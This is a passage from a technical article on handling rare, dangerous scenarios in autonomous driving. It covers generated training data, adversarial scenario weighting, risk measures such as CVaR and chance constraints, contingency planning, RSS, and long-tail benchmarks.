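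Such reconstructions usually need several calibrated cameras, but a dashcam has only one. *OpenLongTail* fills in the missing views. Its software estimates the car's path and the depth of each pixel, then works out where objects in the front view would appear in the side views. It uses earlier front-camera frames for the rear views, because the car has since driven past what those frames show. A video-generation model produces everything else.

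The *OpenLongTail* team used these videos to retrain Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's vision-language driving model, and tested it in AlpaSim on reconstructed rare events.

| Added training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and NVIDIA rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and NVIDIA rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
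| The same, plus Waymo rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The paper highlights the rise in score from 0.534 to 0.748, but the random clips account for 85% of it. The paper describes tests on 53 events, but the scores and collision rates are consistent with a sample of only 18, including two with cyclists and two work zones. If the sample was 18, the fall in collision rate from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two collisions. The policy was tested only in reconstructions of real events. The test is also too small to show whether generated side views are as good as real ones.

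Adding Waymo's events raised the score for uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the datasets. NVIDIA's rare events include 62 cases in which a worker or police officer directs traffic, while Waymo's include none.

Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt their work zones from dashcam video in a simpler form, as object positions on a map. Absolute distances can't be determined from one moving camera's video alone, so they matched the frames to Google Street View images with known locations. On a sample of nuScenes, the car's reconstructed path had a median error of at most 10 centimetres, but a whole scene could still be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map.

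One filter for faulty reconstructions replays the human driver's path in each scene and keeps the scene only if the path scores above 90 out of 100. It kept 2,201 of 4,244 scenes. The filter may also remove useful scenes, because the simulator deducts points for hard braking and near misses. On an established set of difficult fleet recordings, human driving scores 85, which is below the cutoff.

Training on the work zones from all 17 cities raised the score of PlanTF, a learned planner, from 17.7 to about 24, with most of the gain coming from the first ten cities. A rule-based planner without that training scored 53.0. The work zones are real, but the planners were again tested in simulation, where they received every object's true position. To test whether a car would recognise the cones, engineers would also have to render realistic images. Ghosh and colleagues found that their depth estimates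 reduced errors in rendered cones by 20% on a measure of visual similarity.

### Generating sensor data with a world model

A driving world model predicts what the sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's actions. It can produce objects that were never in the original footage. Waymo (2026) adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general world model trained on a large collection of videos, to generate camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect."

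Video pre-training may teach the model what an elephant looks like, but ordinary video contains no lidar, so the model presumably has to extrapolate the elephant's lidar returns from those of other objects. Waymo says its system drives billions of virtual miles before it meets scenarios on public roads, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. That figure measures the amount of simulation, not how much generated scenarios improve driving.

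*HelloWorld* (2026), which presents a model that generates video for seven cameras, argues that such a model must let engineers control the scene as well as produce realistic images. The model must also generate each moment without access to later ones and keep working from its own earlier output, where small errors can build up. Speed is another constraint. *M4World* (2026) reports generating 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and lidar on eight high-end processors. At that rate, a 20-second scene with ten frames a second would take about 87 seconds to generate.

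The evidence that these videos improve driving is thin. Seyam and colleagues note that developers have mostly used generated driving video, including output from NVIDIA's Cosmos platform, for perception tasks such as object detection. *M4World*, for example, uses generated videos of tree-hauling trucks to improve perception training. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows tigers and horses on the road but scores its videos on visual quality. Wayve's GAIA models and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams also have practical limits. *OpenLongTail* groups them with generators that either produce inconsistent camera views or need inputs such as 3D boxes and lidar, which dashcam clips lack.

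The usual quality scores, FID and FVD, compare the overall statistics of generated and real images or videos. If a model draws the wrong word on a flagger's paddle in one frame per thousand, the score will barely change. These scores therefore give little weight to rare errors, much as average path error does.

### How generated scenarios mislead a policy

A simulated attacker can obey the laws of physics and still drive unlike any human. Seyam and colleagues' attacker uses the ego vehicle's predicted path to time the collision, which a distracted driver would not do. A policy trained against it may learn to defend against malicious drivers instead of careless ones. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* warns that overly aggressive attackers can also destabilise training. Simulated traffic can also be too passive. The reactive cars in Ghosh and colleagues' simulator follow the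 centre of the road and don't negotiate merges or obey flaggers.

Generated images can also fail to match their labels. Suppose a human driver waited because a van was alongside, but the van was outside the dashcam's view. If the generator leaves the side lane empty, the policy learns to wait for no visible reason. Generated views can show the wrong traffic even when they are consistent with each other. On unseen scenes, *OpenLongTail* produced side views that agreed well with each other geometrically, but the typical pixel differed from the real image by more than a fifth of the full brightness range.

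If every generated clip contains a hazard, a policy could learn to brake for the generator's visual artefacts. Engineers can reduce this risk by rendering ordinary driving with the same generator. They should also test the policy on images from another source, as Seyam and colleagues did.

Some scenarios have no safe response. Suppose a stationary truck becomes visible 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 29 metres a second, and the lanes beside it are full. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 89 metres to stop. Training on this scene could penalize the policy whatever it does. Seyam and colleagues rejected 15% of their attacks because no escape was possible.

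However, rejecting such scenes also discards cases where the car could have avoided the crash by slowing down earlier. At 20 metres a second, the same car could stop in 49 metres. If a bend had hidden the truck, the car should have slowed down before the scene began. Engineers can often make an unavoidable crash useful by starting the simulation several seconds earlier.

Training on too many adversarial scenarios can make a policy overcautious. Suppose one van in 10,000 cuts in on real roads, but one in three does in training. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 times the penalty for braking, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a cut-in is above about 0.1%. The policy would learn to brake beside every van, even though the real probability is a tenth of that threshold.

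Chen and colleagues trained policies on different mixtures of difficult and ordinary scenarios. The policy trained with one difficult scenario for every two ordinary ones crashed in 50% of difficult trips. With one for every four, eight or sixteen, the crash rate was 27% to 30%. The highest share of difficult scenarios therefore made the policy worse at handling them, although the study used only three training runs per mixture. In ordinary traffic, the policy trained on that share was 5% slower than the fastest comparison policy, so excessive caution was not a large problem there.

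Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, argue that realism, difficulty and risk are unreliable guides to a scenario's training value. They train policies on competing mixtures of scenarios and keep the mixtures that produce the best driving. They report that this cut performance loss by up to 25% compared with training on replayed scenarios. The best mixtures changed as training progressed.

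### Adding probabilities to generated scenarios

Seyam and colleagues' attacks made SparseDrive crash in 32 of 50 scenes, but this doesn't mean that it would crash in 64% of real conflicts. The search selected those scenes because they were likely to cause a crash. The same is true of any adversarial method, as a formula from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) shows. Its ideal attacker chooses a movement Y with probability

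P_adv(Y) = P(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ) / Z

Here P(Y) is the movement's probability in ordinary traffic, according to a traffic model, and J(Y) is the reward the policy earns when it meets that movement. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ is a training setting, and lower values concentrate the attacks on the policy's worst failures.

The van cuts in once in 10,000 encounters. If the policy's reward is 10 when the van stays in its lane and −10 when it cuts in, cut-ins make up 1.5% of generated scenarios at τ = 4, 69% at τ = 2, and almost 100% at τ = 1. The real rate of cut-ins is the same at every τ, so their share of the generated scenarios does not show how often they happen on the road.

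An engineer can recover a real frequency by multiplying each result by P(Y) / P_adv(Y). Suppose the policy crashes in 10% of the cut-ins and never otherwise. With τ = 2, about 6.9% of generated scenarios end in a crash. After the correction, the crash rate is 0.001% of encounters with a van. If the car has one such encounter every 10 miles, it crashes once per million miles.

A full scenario needs more than one probability. Ye and colleagues write the probability of a simulated drive X as

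P(X) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ P(bₜ | sₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)

The terms are the probability of the starting situation s₀, of the other road users' behaviour b, of the policy's action a, and of the next situation given both. A risk estimate also needs the number of such starting situations per mile and the harm each crash would cause. Engineers also have to check the simulator's failure rate against real driving. If the policy crashes twice as often in simulated cut-ins as in real ones, the risk estimate will be twice as high as it should be.

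The traffic model has few examples of the rare movements that matter most, so its P(Y) is least reliable for them. If vans really cut in once in 1,000 encounters, the example above underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. Any exact path found by an optimised attack has a probability of essentially zero, so the engineer needs the total probability of all similar cut-ins and the policy's crash rate across them.

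P and P_adv are usually unknown for a video generated from a text prompt, so their ratio can't be used to correct the results. For an elephant on the road, an engineer would have to estimate how often such encounters happen from data outside the simulator, such as police records of large animals on roads, and then generate enough varied encounters to measure how often the policy fails.

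## Choosing a planning objective that counts rare harm

The probability of a rare event affects how a car drives only if the planner uses it to choose a path. A planner usually scores several candidate paths and picks the best one. The planning objective is the rule that turns the possible outcomes of each path into a score, and some objectives give no weight to a rare collision even when the prediction is accurate.

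Suppose a car is nearing a crossing hidden behind a parked truck. In this invented example, keeping speed carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. The penalty is 10,000 if the car collides and 0 if it doesn't. Slowing down adds a penalty of 2, mainly for the delay, and cuts the chance of the same collision to 1 in 1,000,000.

### Four rules applied to the hidden crossing

Let C be the uncertain cost of a plan. The four main rules are:

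- **Expected cost.** Choose the plan with the lowest average cost, E[C].
- **Chance constraint.** Choose the plan with the lowest ordinary cost, such as delay, among those with P(collision) ≤ ε.
- **CVaR.** Choose the plan with the lowest average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, which equals min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }.
- **Worst case.** Choose the plan with the lowest maximum cost over all the futures considered possible.

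| Rule | Keep speed | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.00 | 2.01 | Keep speed |
| Chance limit of 1 in 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Keep speed |
| Chance limit of 1 in 100,000 | Not allowed | Allowed | Slow down |
| CVaR over the worst 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 | Slow down |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 10,002 | Keep speed |

Expected cost multiplies the collision's harm by its probability, without the implicit discounting that occurs in training. The car keeps its speed because slowing has a cost of 2 and prevents only 0.99 of expected harm. It would slow if the cost of a collision were above about 20,200, so underestimating that cost by a factor of two or three could change the car's decision.

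A chance constraint treats any risk below its limit as zero and ignores how severe the collision would be. If the collision cost were 10 million instead of 10,000, the expected cost would be 12 for slowing and 1,000 for keeping speed, but a limit of 1 in 1,000 would still allow the car to keep its speed. The limit also applies to each plan, not each mile. If the car met a hidden crossing every 10 miles, the same limit would permit one collision every 10,000 miles on average. Engineers need to convert the limit to a per-mile rate before comparing it with the acceptable-risk figures in safety standards.

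CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes gives the collision 1,000 times the weight it has in expected cost. Any fraction α between about 1 in a million and 49% would also favour slowing. Over a million crossings, slowing would prevent 99 of 100 collisions, reducing the total cost by 990,000, but the delays would add 2 million. Someone who still prefers slowing may believe that the collision cost is set too low.

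Worst-case planning ranks plans by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Both plans can end in the same collision, so the one without the delay ranks higher, and staying parked would rank above both if it were an option.

### Axioms for measuring risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose six axioms for any sensible measure of risk. They ask how much money a regulator should require a robot's owner to set aside to cover possible losses:

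1. If one plan never costs less than another, it is at least as risky.
2. Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
3. Multiplying every cost by a number multiplies the risk by the same number.
4. The risk of two activities together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
5. If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add up exactly.
6. Plans with the same distribution of costs are equally risky.

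A common measure that adds the variance to the average cost fails the first axiom. In one of their examples, a controller has four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but a robot minimizing this measure would choose the second, because the first controller's costs vary more and give it a score of 3.75 against 3.44.

Value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that a plan exceeds with probability at most α, fails the fourth axiom. Requiring VaR to be at most zero is the same as imposing the chance constraint P(C > 0) ≤ α, where C is the plan's cost. In another example, one plan has a 20% chance of costing 10¹⁰, and its alternative never costs more than 3. With α set to 30%, the first plan has a VaR of 1.99 and the alternative has a VaR of 2, so minimising VaR selects the first plan, while minimising CVaR selects the alternative.

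Expected cost, CVaR and worst case all satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms don't determine whether the car should keep its speed or slow down at the hidden crossing. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning which measure to use from how people assess risk in the same setting.

CVaR can also give inconsistent answers over time. Suppose a car will soon face situation A or B with equal probability. The cost in A is equally likely to be 4, −4 or −4, where a negative cost is a benefit, and the cost in B is always 0. The average over the worst two-thirds of outcomes is 0 in either situation, but it is 1 when calculated beforehand over both situations together. A planner with a limit of 0 would therefore reject a plan that it is certain to accept once it knows which situation it faces. Applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, avoids this inconsistency, but Majumdar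 and Pavone acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

### Futures that the planner never considers

A planner usually estimates risk by sampling possible futures from a prediction model and calculating the cost of each path in each future. If it samples 100 futures at the hidden crossing, the chance that none contains a collision for the faster plan is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The estimated cost is then 0 for keeping speed and 2 for slowing, so every rule in the table favors keeping speed. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which corresponds to a tenth of one sample.

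In the other 1% of runs, the collision probability appears to be at least 1%, a hundred times too high, and the car brakes. A planner that drew new samples ten times a second during a five-second approach would have a 39% chance of at least one such false alarm. It would need about 30,000 futures for a 95% chance of including a collision, and about a million to estimate the collision probability to within roughly 10%.

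In *RAP*, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) ran a simple simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian who may walk slowly or quickly. Over 500 episodes, a planner that minimised CVaR chose significantly more dangerous paths when it used fewer than 16 samples. *RAP* instead estimates CVaR from many samples during training, and trains the predictor to exaggerate dangerous movements until the average cost of its predictions equals that CVaR. An ordinary planner can then account for risk by averaging the cost over a few samples.

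The planners were also tested with pedestrians who walked 25% more slowly than in training. The table shows a cost based on time to collision, where lower is better.

| Predictor and planner | 64 samples | 1 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, average cost | 0.44 | Not reported |
| Ordinary predictor, CVaR | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Risk-biased predictor, average cost | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With one sample, CVaR was no better than ignoring risk, because the average of the worst part of a single sample is just that sample. The biased predictor kept its advantage. But the dangerous behaviour, walking slowly, was about as common as the safe one, so the experiment does not show that the method works for events as rare as 1 in 10,000. Nishimura and colleagues warn that the method may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophic events.

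More samples do not help if the prediction module has already dropped the rare future, as in the earlier example of a swerving van. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of futures by merging predictions that leave the car similar room to drive. This keeps every predicted movement in some group, but it cannot restore one the predictor never produced.

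Another solution is to keep the rare future as a separate branch with its own probability. At the hidden crossing, two branches weighted 0.9999 and 0.0001 give the exact answer without sampling. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses a similar two-branch calculation to train a planner. CVaR averages over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, so if the worse branch has a probability p smaller than τ, it gets a weight of p/τ. With p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.001, its weight is 10% instead of 0.01%. The method depends on an accurate estimate of p.

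Recent end-to-end planners often use CVaR with very few futures. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scores 64 candidate paths in four imagined futures each. It estimates ten quantiles of each path's outcome and calculates CVaR from the worst two, a tail of 20%. It improved on the scores of the planner it builds on, from 93.1 to 94.2 on NAVSIM's first version, from 48.3 to 51.3 on its second, and from 35.7 to 39.5 in the closed-loop HUGSIM simulator. These gains come from the whole scoring system, including the imagined futures, so they don't measure the effect of CVaR alone.

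If the collision had its correct probability, a 20% tail would be enough to favour slowing at the hidden crossing, by 2.05 to 5. A bigger limitation is that the four futures count equally. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would either be missing or count as one future in four, and counting it that heavily would make the car far too cautious. The score also subtracts a penalty for variation between futures. If the penalty is large enough, the planner could reject a path that is never worse than its alternative, the same fault that Majumdar and Pavone found in measures based on variance.

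Papers also use different conventions to specify the tail. Nishimura and colleagues' setting of 0.95 means the worst 5% of outcomes, while Zhao and colleagues' setting of 0.2 means the worst 20%. An engineer who confuses the two conventions could average over nearly all outcomes.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Some planners choose the number of samples to guarantee that the probability of a collision stays within a set limit. The planner in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) limits the probability of hitting anyone at any point along a four-second path. Earlier methods usually limited the probability separately for each time step and each pedestrian. In a simulation, a limit of 5% at each of 20 steps allowed plans with a total collision probability of up to 12.7% with four pedestrians and up to 23.1% with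 eight.

Their planner samples S futures and finds a path that avoids a collision in all of them, apart from a few outliers that it may discard. It then counts n, the number of samples that actually affected the path. The collision probability is at most

ε = 1 − [β / (S · C(S, n))]^(1/(S − n))

where C(S, n) is the number of ways to choose n samples from S, and β is the probability that the guarantee fails because the samples were unrepresentative. With n limited to 9 and β set to 1%, a 5% limit requires 1,237 samples. The other rows below apply the same formula to stricter limits.

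| Collision limit per plan | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1,237 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 108,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 16 million |

The limit that favoured slowing at the hidden crossing would thus need 16 million futures every time the car replanned. De Groot and colleagues say that limits of 0.5% or below may demand too much computation. In a test with a simulated car that was supposed to replan every 100 milliseconds, planning with even the 5% limit took 88 milliseconds on average and up to 135.

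The formula is cautious, and the plans in the pedestrian simulations had a collision probability of at most about 1.3%. But the guarantee applies only to the predicted distribution of movements. The planner knew the true distribution in those tests, which no car on a real road does. If the predictor gives a hidden pedestrian a probability of zero, that pedestrian will not appear in any of the samples, even if there are 16 million.

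Planners commonly allow for a wrong prediction in one of two ways. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) turns the chance constraint into a stricter CVaR constraint and adds a margin of σ/ε, where σ allows for error in the estimated distribution. Tightening the limit ε from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes this margin 100 times as large, which could rule out every useful path. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) instead compares predicted clearances with those in recorded driving and corrects for the difference. Standard conformal prediction methods like this need at least 9,999 calibration cases to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. They also usually limit the failure rate only on average over all cases, so most of the failures could still occur at hidden crossings.

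### Contingency planning

A planner can often avoid choosing between keeping speed and slowing fully. Contingency planning prepares a response to each of several possible futures before it is clear which will happen. The plan starts with a shared part, called the trunk, and then splits into branches. At the hidden crossing, the car could ease off the accelerator during the trunk, then follow one branch and stop if a pedestrian appears, or follow the other and speed up if the crossing is clear. Both branches must share the same trunk because the car's sensors can't yet detect what is behind the truck.

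Suppose easing off costs 0.5 and lowers the chance of a collision to 1 in 1,000,000. Its expected cost is then 0.51, compared with 1.00 for keeping speed. It also has the lowest CVaR over the worst 0.1%, at 10.5 compared with 12 for slowing fully. Adding a better candidate therefore makes even a planner that minimises expected cost drive cautiously.

This approach suits hidden hazards because the planner can calculate what it needs to be ready for. In the previous section's example, a car could stop for the stationary truck only if it were travelling at about 51 miles an hour or less. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) simulates a similar case with a vehicle hidden behind a crest. A planner that checked only visible obstacles could not stop in time, while the proposed planner slowed before the crest and stopped safely.

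*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) places imaginary vehicles in the hidden area and sets a speed range from the estimated risk, which increases with the length of that area. The car then plans one path to continue the trip and another as a fallback. If engineers included imaginary vehicles but not pedestrians, the car might still drive too fast at a crossing.

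In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish contingency planning from reactive planning, in which the car changes its plan only after it detects an event. They argue that while another driver's choice remains open, the planner should stay ready for each outcome, however unlikely. The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of road users, so a real planner has to leave some out. They describe contingencies as "known unknowns", events whose form engineers can specify in advance. For unusual scenes that the car may misinterpret, they find that current methods rely heavily on testing instead of formal guarantees.

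### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose rules that need no probabilities. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye, makes worst-case assumptions but limits them to behaviour that engineers consider reasonable. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

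d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it could accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f.

How cautious the car is depends heavily on how hard engineers assume the rear car will brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 29 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 75 metres. If engineers assume that b_r is 6 instead of 4, it falls to 37 metres.

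*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the aim as a set of rules mathematically proven to prevent collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the model safe with a computer theorem prover, but only for movement along the road. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the promise of zero accidents assumes every car follows the rules, so a car that follows them can still be hit by one that breaks them.

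RSS solves the sampling problem, because a rule about stopping distance applies even if a hazard appears in none of 100 samples. At the hidden crossing, engineers could require the car to drive slowly enough to stop for a pedestrian moving at any reasonable speed. The car would slow whether a pedestrian appeared at one crossing in 100 or one in a million. But RSS gives no weight to events outside its assumptions, such as a cyclist who emerges faster than the engineers considered reasonable. The assumptions act as a cut-off, like the one in a chance constraint, except that engineers set it by judgement instead of probability. The rules also don't protect against objects that the car fails to detect.

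### The objection that cautious planners freeze

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they may keep a car from making progress. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal was to never crash "would never leave the garage". In traffic, a planner that overestimates risk may find no path within its risk limits. The car may then stop, which can be dangerous, especially on a freeway.

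The two RSS distances show how quickly this can happen. To merge between two cars travelling at the same speed, a five-metre car needs a gap as long as itself plus the safe distance ahead and behind. That is about 79 metres with the shorter distance and 154 metres with the longer. If cars pass at random, one every two seconds on average, about 25% of gaps are long enough with the shorter distance, but only 7% with the longer.

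One reply is that planners often freeze because they calculate risk badly. In de Groot and colleagues' simulation with eight pedestrians, their method finished in 15.6 seconds on average, while a baseline with the same guarantee took 18.3. But when pedestrians could suddenly start to cross, their method had three collisions, while the strict baseline had none and took only about half a second longer on average. The collisions happened when a pedestrian turned towards the robot and the planner, despite being less cautious, found no acceptable path and froze.

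Planners can also account for their ability to react later. *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions* (Nair et al., 2023) describes a planner whose responses depend on what other drivers do, and which divides the permitted risk between their possible manoeuvres. This makes it easier to find an acceptable path than if one fixed path had to be safe against all those manoeuvres.

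A car can reduce its uncertainty about other drivers by acting and observing how they respond. In *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025), a small model car had to merge within about 15 metres, and only one of the other cars would let it in. A planner that tested how the others responded merged faster than the two planners it was compared with and kept a similar minimum distance. Each planner had only 12 trials, too few to reveal a rare failure. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) requires a larger safety margin while another driver's intentions are unclear. It adds κ(1/β − 1) to the margin, where κ is a setting and β measures how clear the intentions are. With κ = 1, the added margin falls from 4 to 0.25 as β rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

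If no path meets the limit, a planner can accept a small, recorded amount of extra risk instead of freezing. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) penalises this extra risk, caps it at each step and limits how much can build up over a period. The cap needs the same scrutiny as the original limit, because a planner that uses its full allowance at every crossing is in effect following a looser limit.

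These methods remove caution that comes from poor estimates or inflexible plans, but the car still loses time when it slows for a real hazard that rarely appears. If it slows at 10,000 hidden crossings, there will usually be nobody at 9,999 of them.

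## Measuring performance on rare scenarios

After a developer retrains a policy or changes its planner, an average score over mostly ordinary test scenes is a poor measure of whether the policy now handles rare events better. Suppose a test has 9,990 ordinary scenes and 10 with a fallen rider. Version A scores 95 out of 100 on the ordinary scenes and 90 on the other 10, for an average of 95.0. Version B scores 95.2 on the ordinary scenes but hits every rider and scores zero on the other 10. Its average is still higher, at 95.1, so a developer who chose by average would release it.

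### Waymo's long-tail benchmark

One remedy is to test only on unusual scenes. Xu and colleagues built Waymo's long-tail dataset with the automatic filter and human review described earlier. It has 4,021 segments, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. They give the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last about 22 hours. One of the 11 categories, Spotlight, consists of difficult scenes that people chose after searching the logs with Gemini.

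In each segment, labellers mark the moment when the car has to make a decision. They are instructed to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. The motion history may therefore include the start of the braking or swerve, and a planner could continue that motion without recognising the hazard.

A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths from that moment. Software narrows them to about a dozen, and human raters pick three, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for being unsafe, illegal or late to react, and 1 for needless braking or poor progress. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults, but the basic deduction for a collision is the same as for a traffic violation.

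The rater feedback score compares a planner's path with each of the three rated paths, three and five seconds ahead:

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the rated path's score, and m is the planner's sideways or lengthwise distance from that path divided by the permitted distance in that direction, whichever ratio is larger. At 11 metres a second or more, the permitted sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The lengthwise limits are four times as large, and all limits shrink at lower speeds. The planner keeps the best of its three scores at each time. The final score is the average over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

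For example, a planner that is 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect path after three seconds scores 6.3 at that point. If it is 1.8 metres to the side after five seconds, it scores 10 there, for an average of 8.2. It would get the same score even if a flagger were standing where it is at five seconds. Because the minimum score is 4, a clumsy path and a fatal one can also score the same. An average of 8.1 could in principle come from a planner that scored 10 in 68% of scenes and 4 in the other 32%.

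### The best scores

The highest published score is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which adjusts how strongly the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model, influences its path. A month later, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110 for a smaller planner that examines the parts of the image along each candidate path. The comparison table in *GGDriver* leaves out the 8.135 score.

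These differences are small. If individual scene scores had a standard deviation of 2, an average over 1,505 scenes would have a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the two planners. Both methods also train on the rater score, so they may have learned features of it that have little to do with safety. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that training on such rewards can overfit to a metric's thresholds, and that preference scores do not replace closed-loop validation.

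An average can hide weak results even in a long-tail benchmark. The table shows scores that *DriveMA* (2026) reports for all categories and for Spotlight alone.

| Planner | All categories | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 6.670 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 6.654 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 |
| DriveMA-2B | 8.060 | 7.251 |

DiffusionLTF beats Swin-Trajectory overall but does worse on the hand-picked scenes. UniPlan and FROST-Drive are only 0.08 apart overall, but 0.44 apart on Spotlight.

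### Whether a small error means a safe path

Path error and human ratings often rank planners differently. FROST-Drive has the largest average path error of the ten planners that *GGDriver* compares, at 3.57 metres over five seconds, but three of the others have lower rater scores. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures.

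Neither path error nor rater score is a reliable guide to safety. In the study of 151 Waymo scenes described earlier, the planner with the lowest path error introduced new threats most often. Sun and colleagues also sorted the paths by rater score and found new threats in 40% of the highest-scoring group. They attribute this partly to each scene having only three rated paths, which may not include the one the human driver took.

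The team's threat labels also have weaknesses. The three researchers who labelled Poutine's paths agreed on 79% of scenes, but annotators from outside the project were less consistent. The team also tested its own reconstruction of Poutine, because the planner's developers had not released their code.

Sun and colleagues argue that a good measure should identify the same scenes as difficult for different planners. When they took the worst tenth of scenes for Poutine and for RAP, the two sets overlapped by 56% when ranked by path error and by 25% when ranked by rater score. The sets of scenes in which each planner introduced new threats overlapped by 73%. This comparison favours the threat labels because each planner introduced threats in more than half of all scenes, and two sets that large overlap heavily by chance. The 56% and 25% figures are consistent with 9 and 4 shared scenes out of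 16, so they differ by only about five scenes.

### Open-loop and closed-loop results

Seo and Joa's tests in the AlpaSim simulator show how an open-loop comparison can miss a possible safety problem. Removing Alpamayo's written reasoning brought its paths slightly closer to the recorded drives, lowering an error measure by 3.3%. But when each version controlled the car in 300 scenes, the one without reasoning had 21 at-fault collisions and the original had 13. Each version drove each scene only once, so chance could explain the difference.

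NeuroNCAP, the closed-loop benchmark used earlier to test training on generated attacks, stages conflicts with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. According to Seyam and colleagues, the planner DiffusionDrive collided in 7% of runs with stationary vehicles, 57% with oncoming vehicles and 50% with crossing vehicles. The planner's overall collision rate of 37.5% gives the three types equal weight. Counting every run equally lowers the rate to 29%, because the benchmark includes more runs with stationary vehicles. The planner had detected the other vehicle in 96% of the collisions, so better detection alone would probably prevent few of them.

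Challenger tests planners on generated video of cut-ins, sudden lane changes and vehicles emerging from blind spots. Seyam and colleagues cite collision rates on these videos of up to 26 times those on ordinary nuScenes scenes. They describe Challenger as open loop because the planner's choices do not change the video, though later work sometimes groups it with closed-loop tests. The factor of 26 is for the worst-affected planner and depends on a baseline that may be very low. For example, if a planner's paths collided in 0.1% of ordinary scenes, a 26-fold increase would bring the rate to 2.6%.

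Like the earlier results on generated attacks, these rates do not show how often a car would crash on the road. Estimating that requires either enough real driving or a simulation that accounts for how often each conflict happens.

### The rule of three

By the same formula as before, the chance of seeing no events in n miles at a rate of r per mile is e^(−rn), or 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without an event, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

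3 / n

The American fatality rate in 2023 was 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a policy's rate is no higher would take 3 / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸), or about 240 million miles without a death. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 380 million miles.

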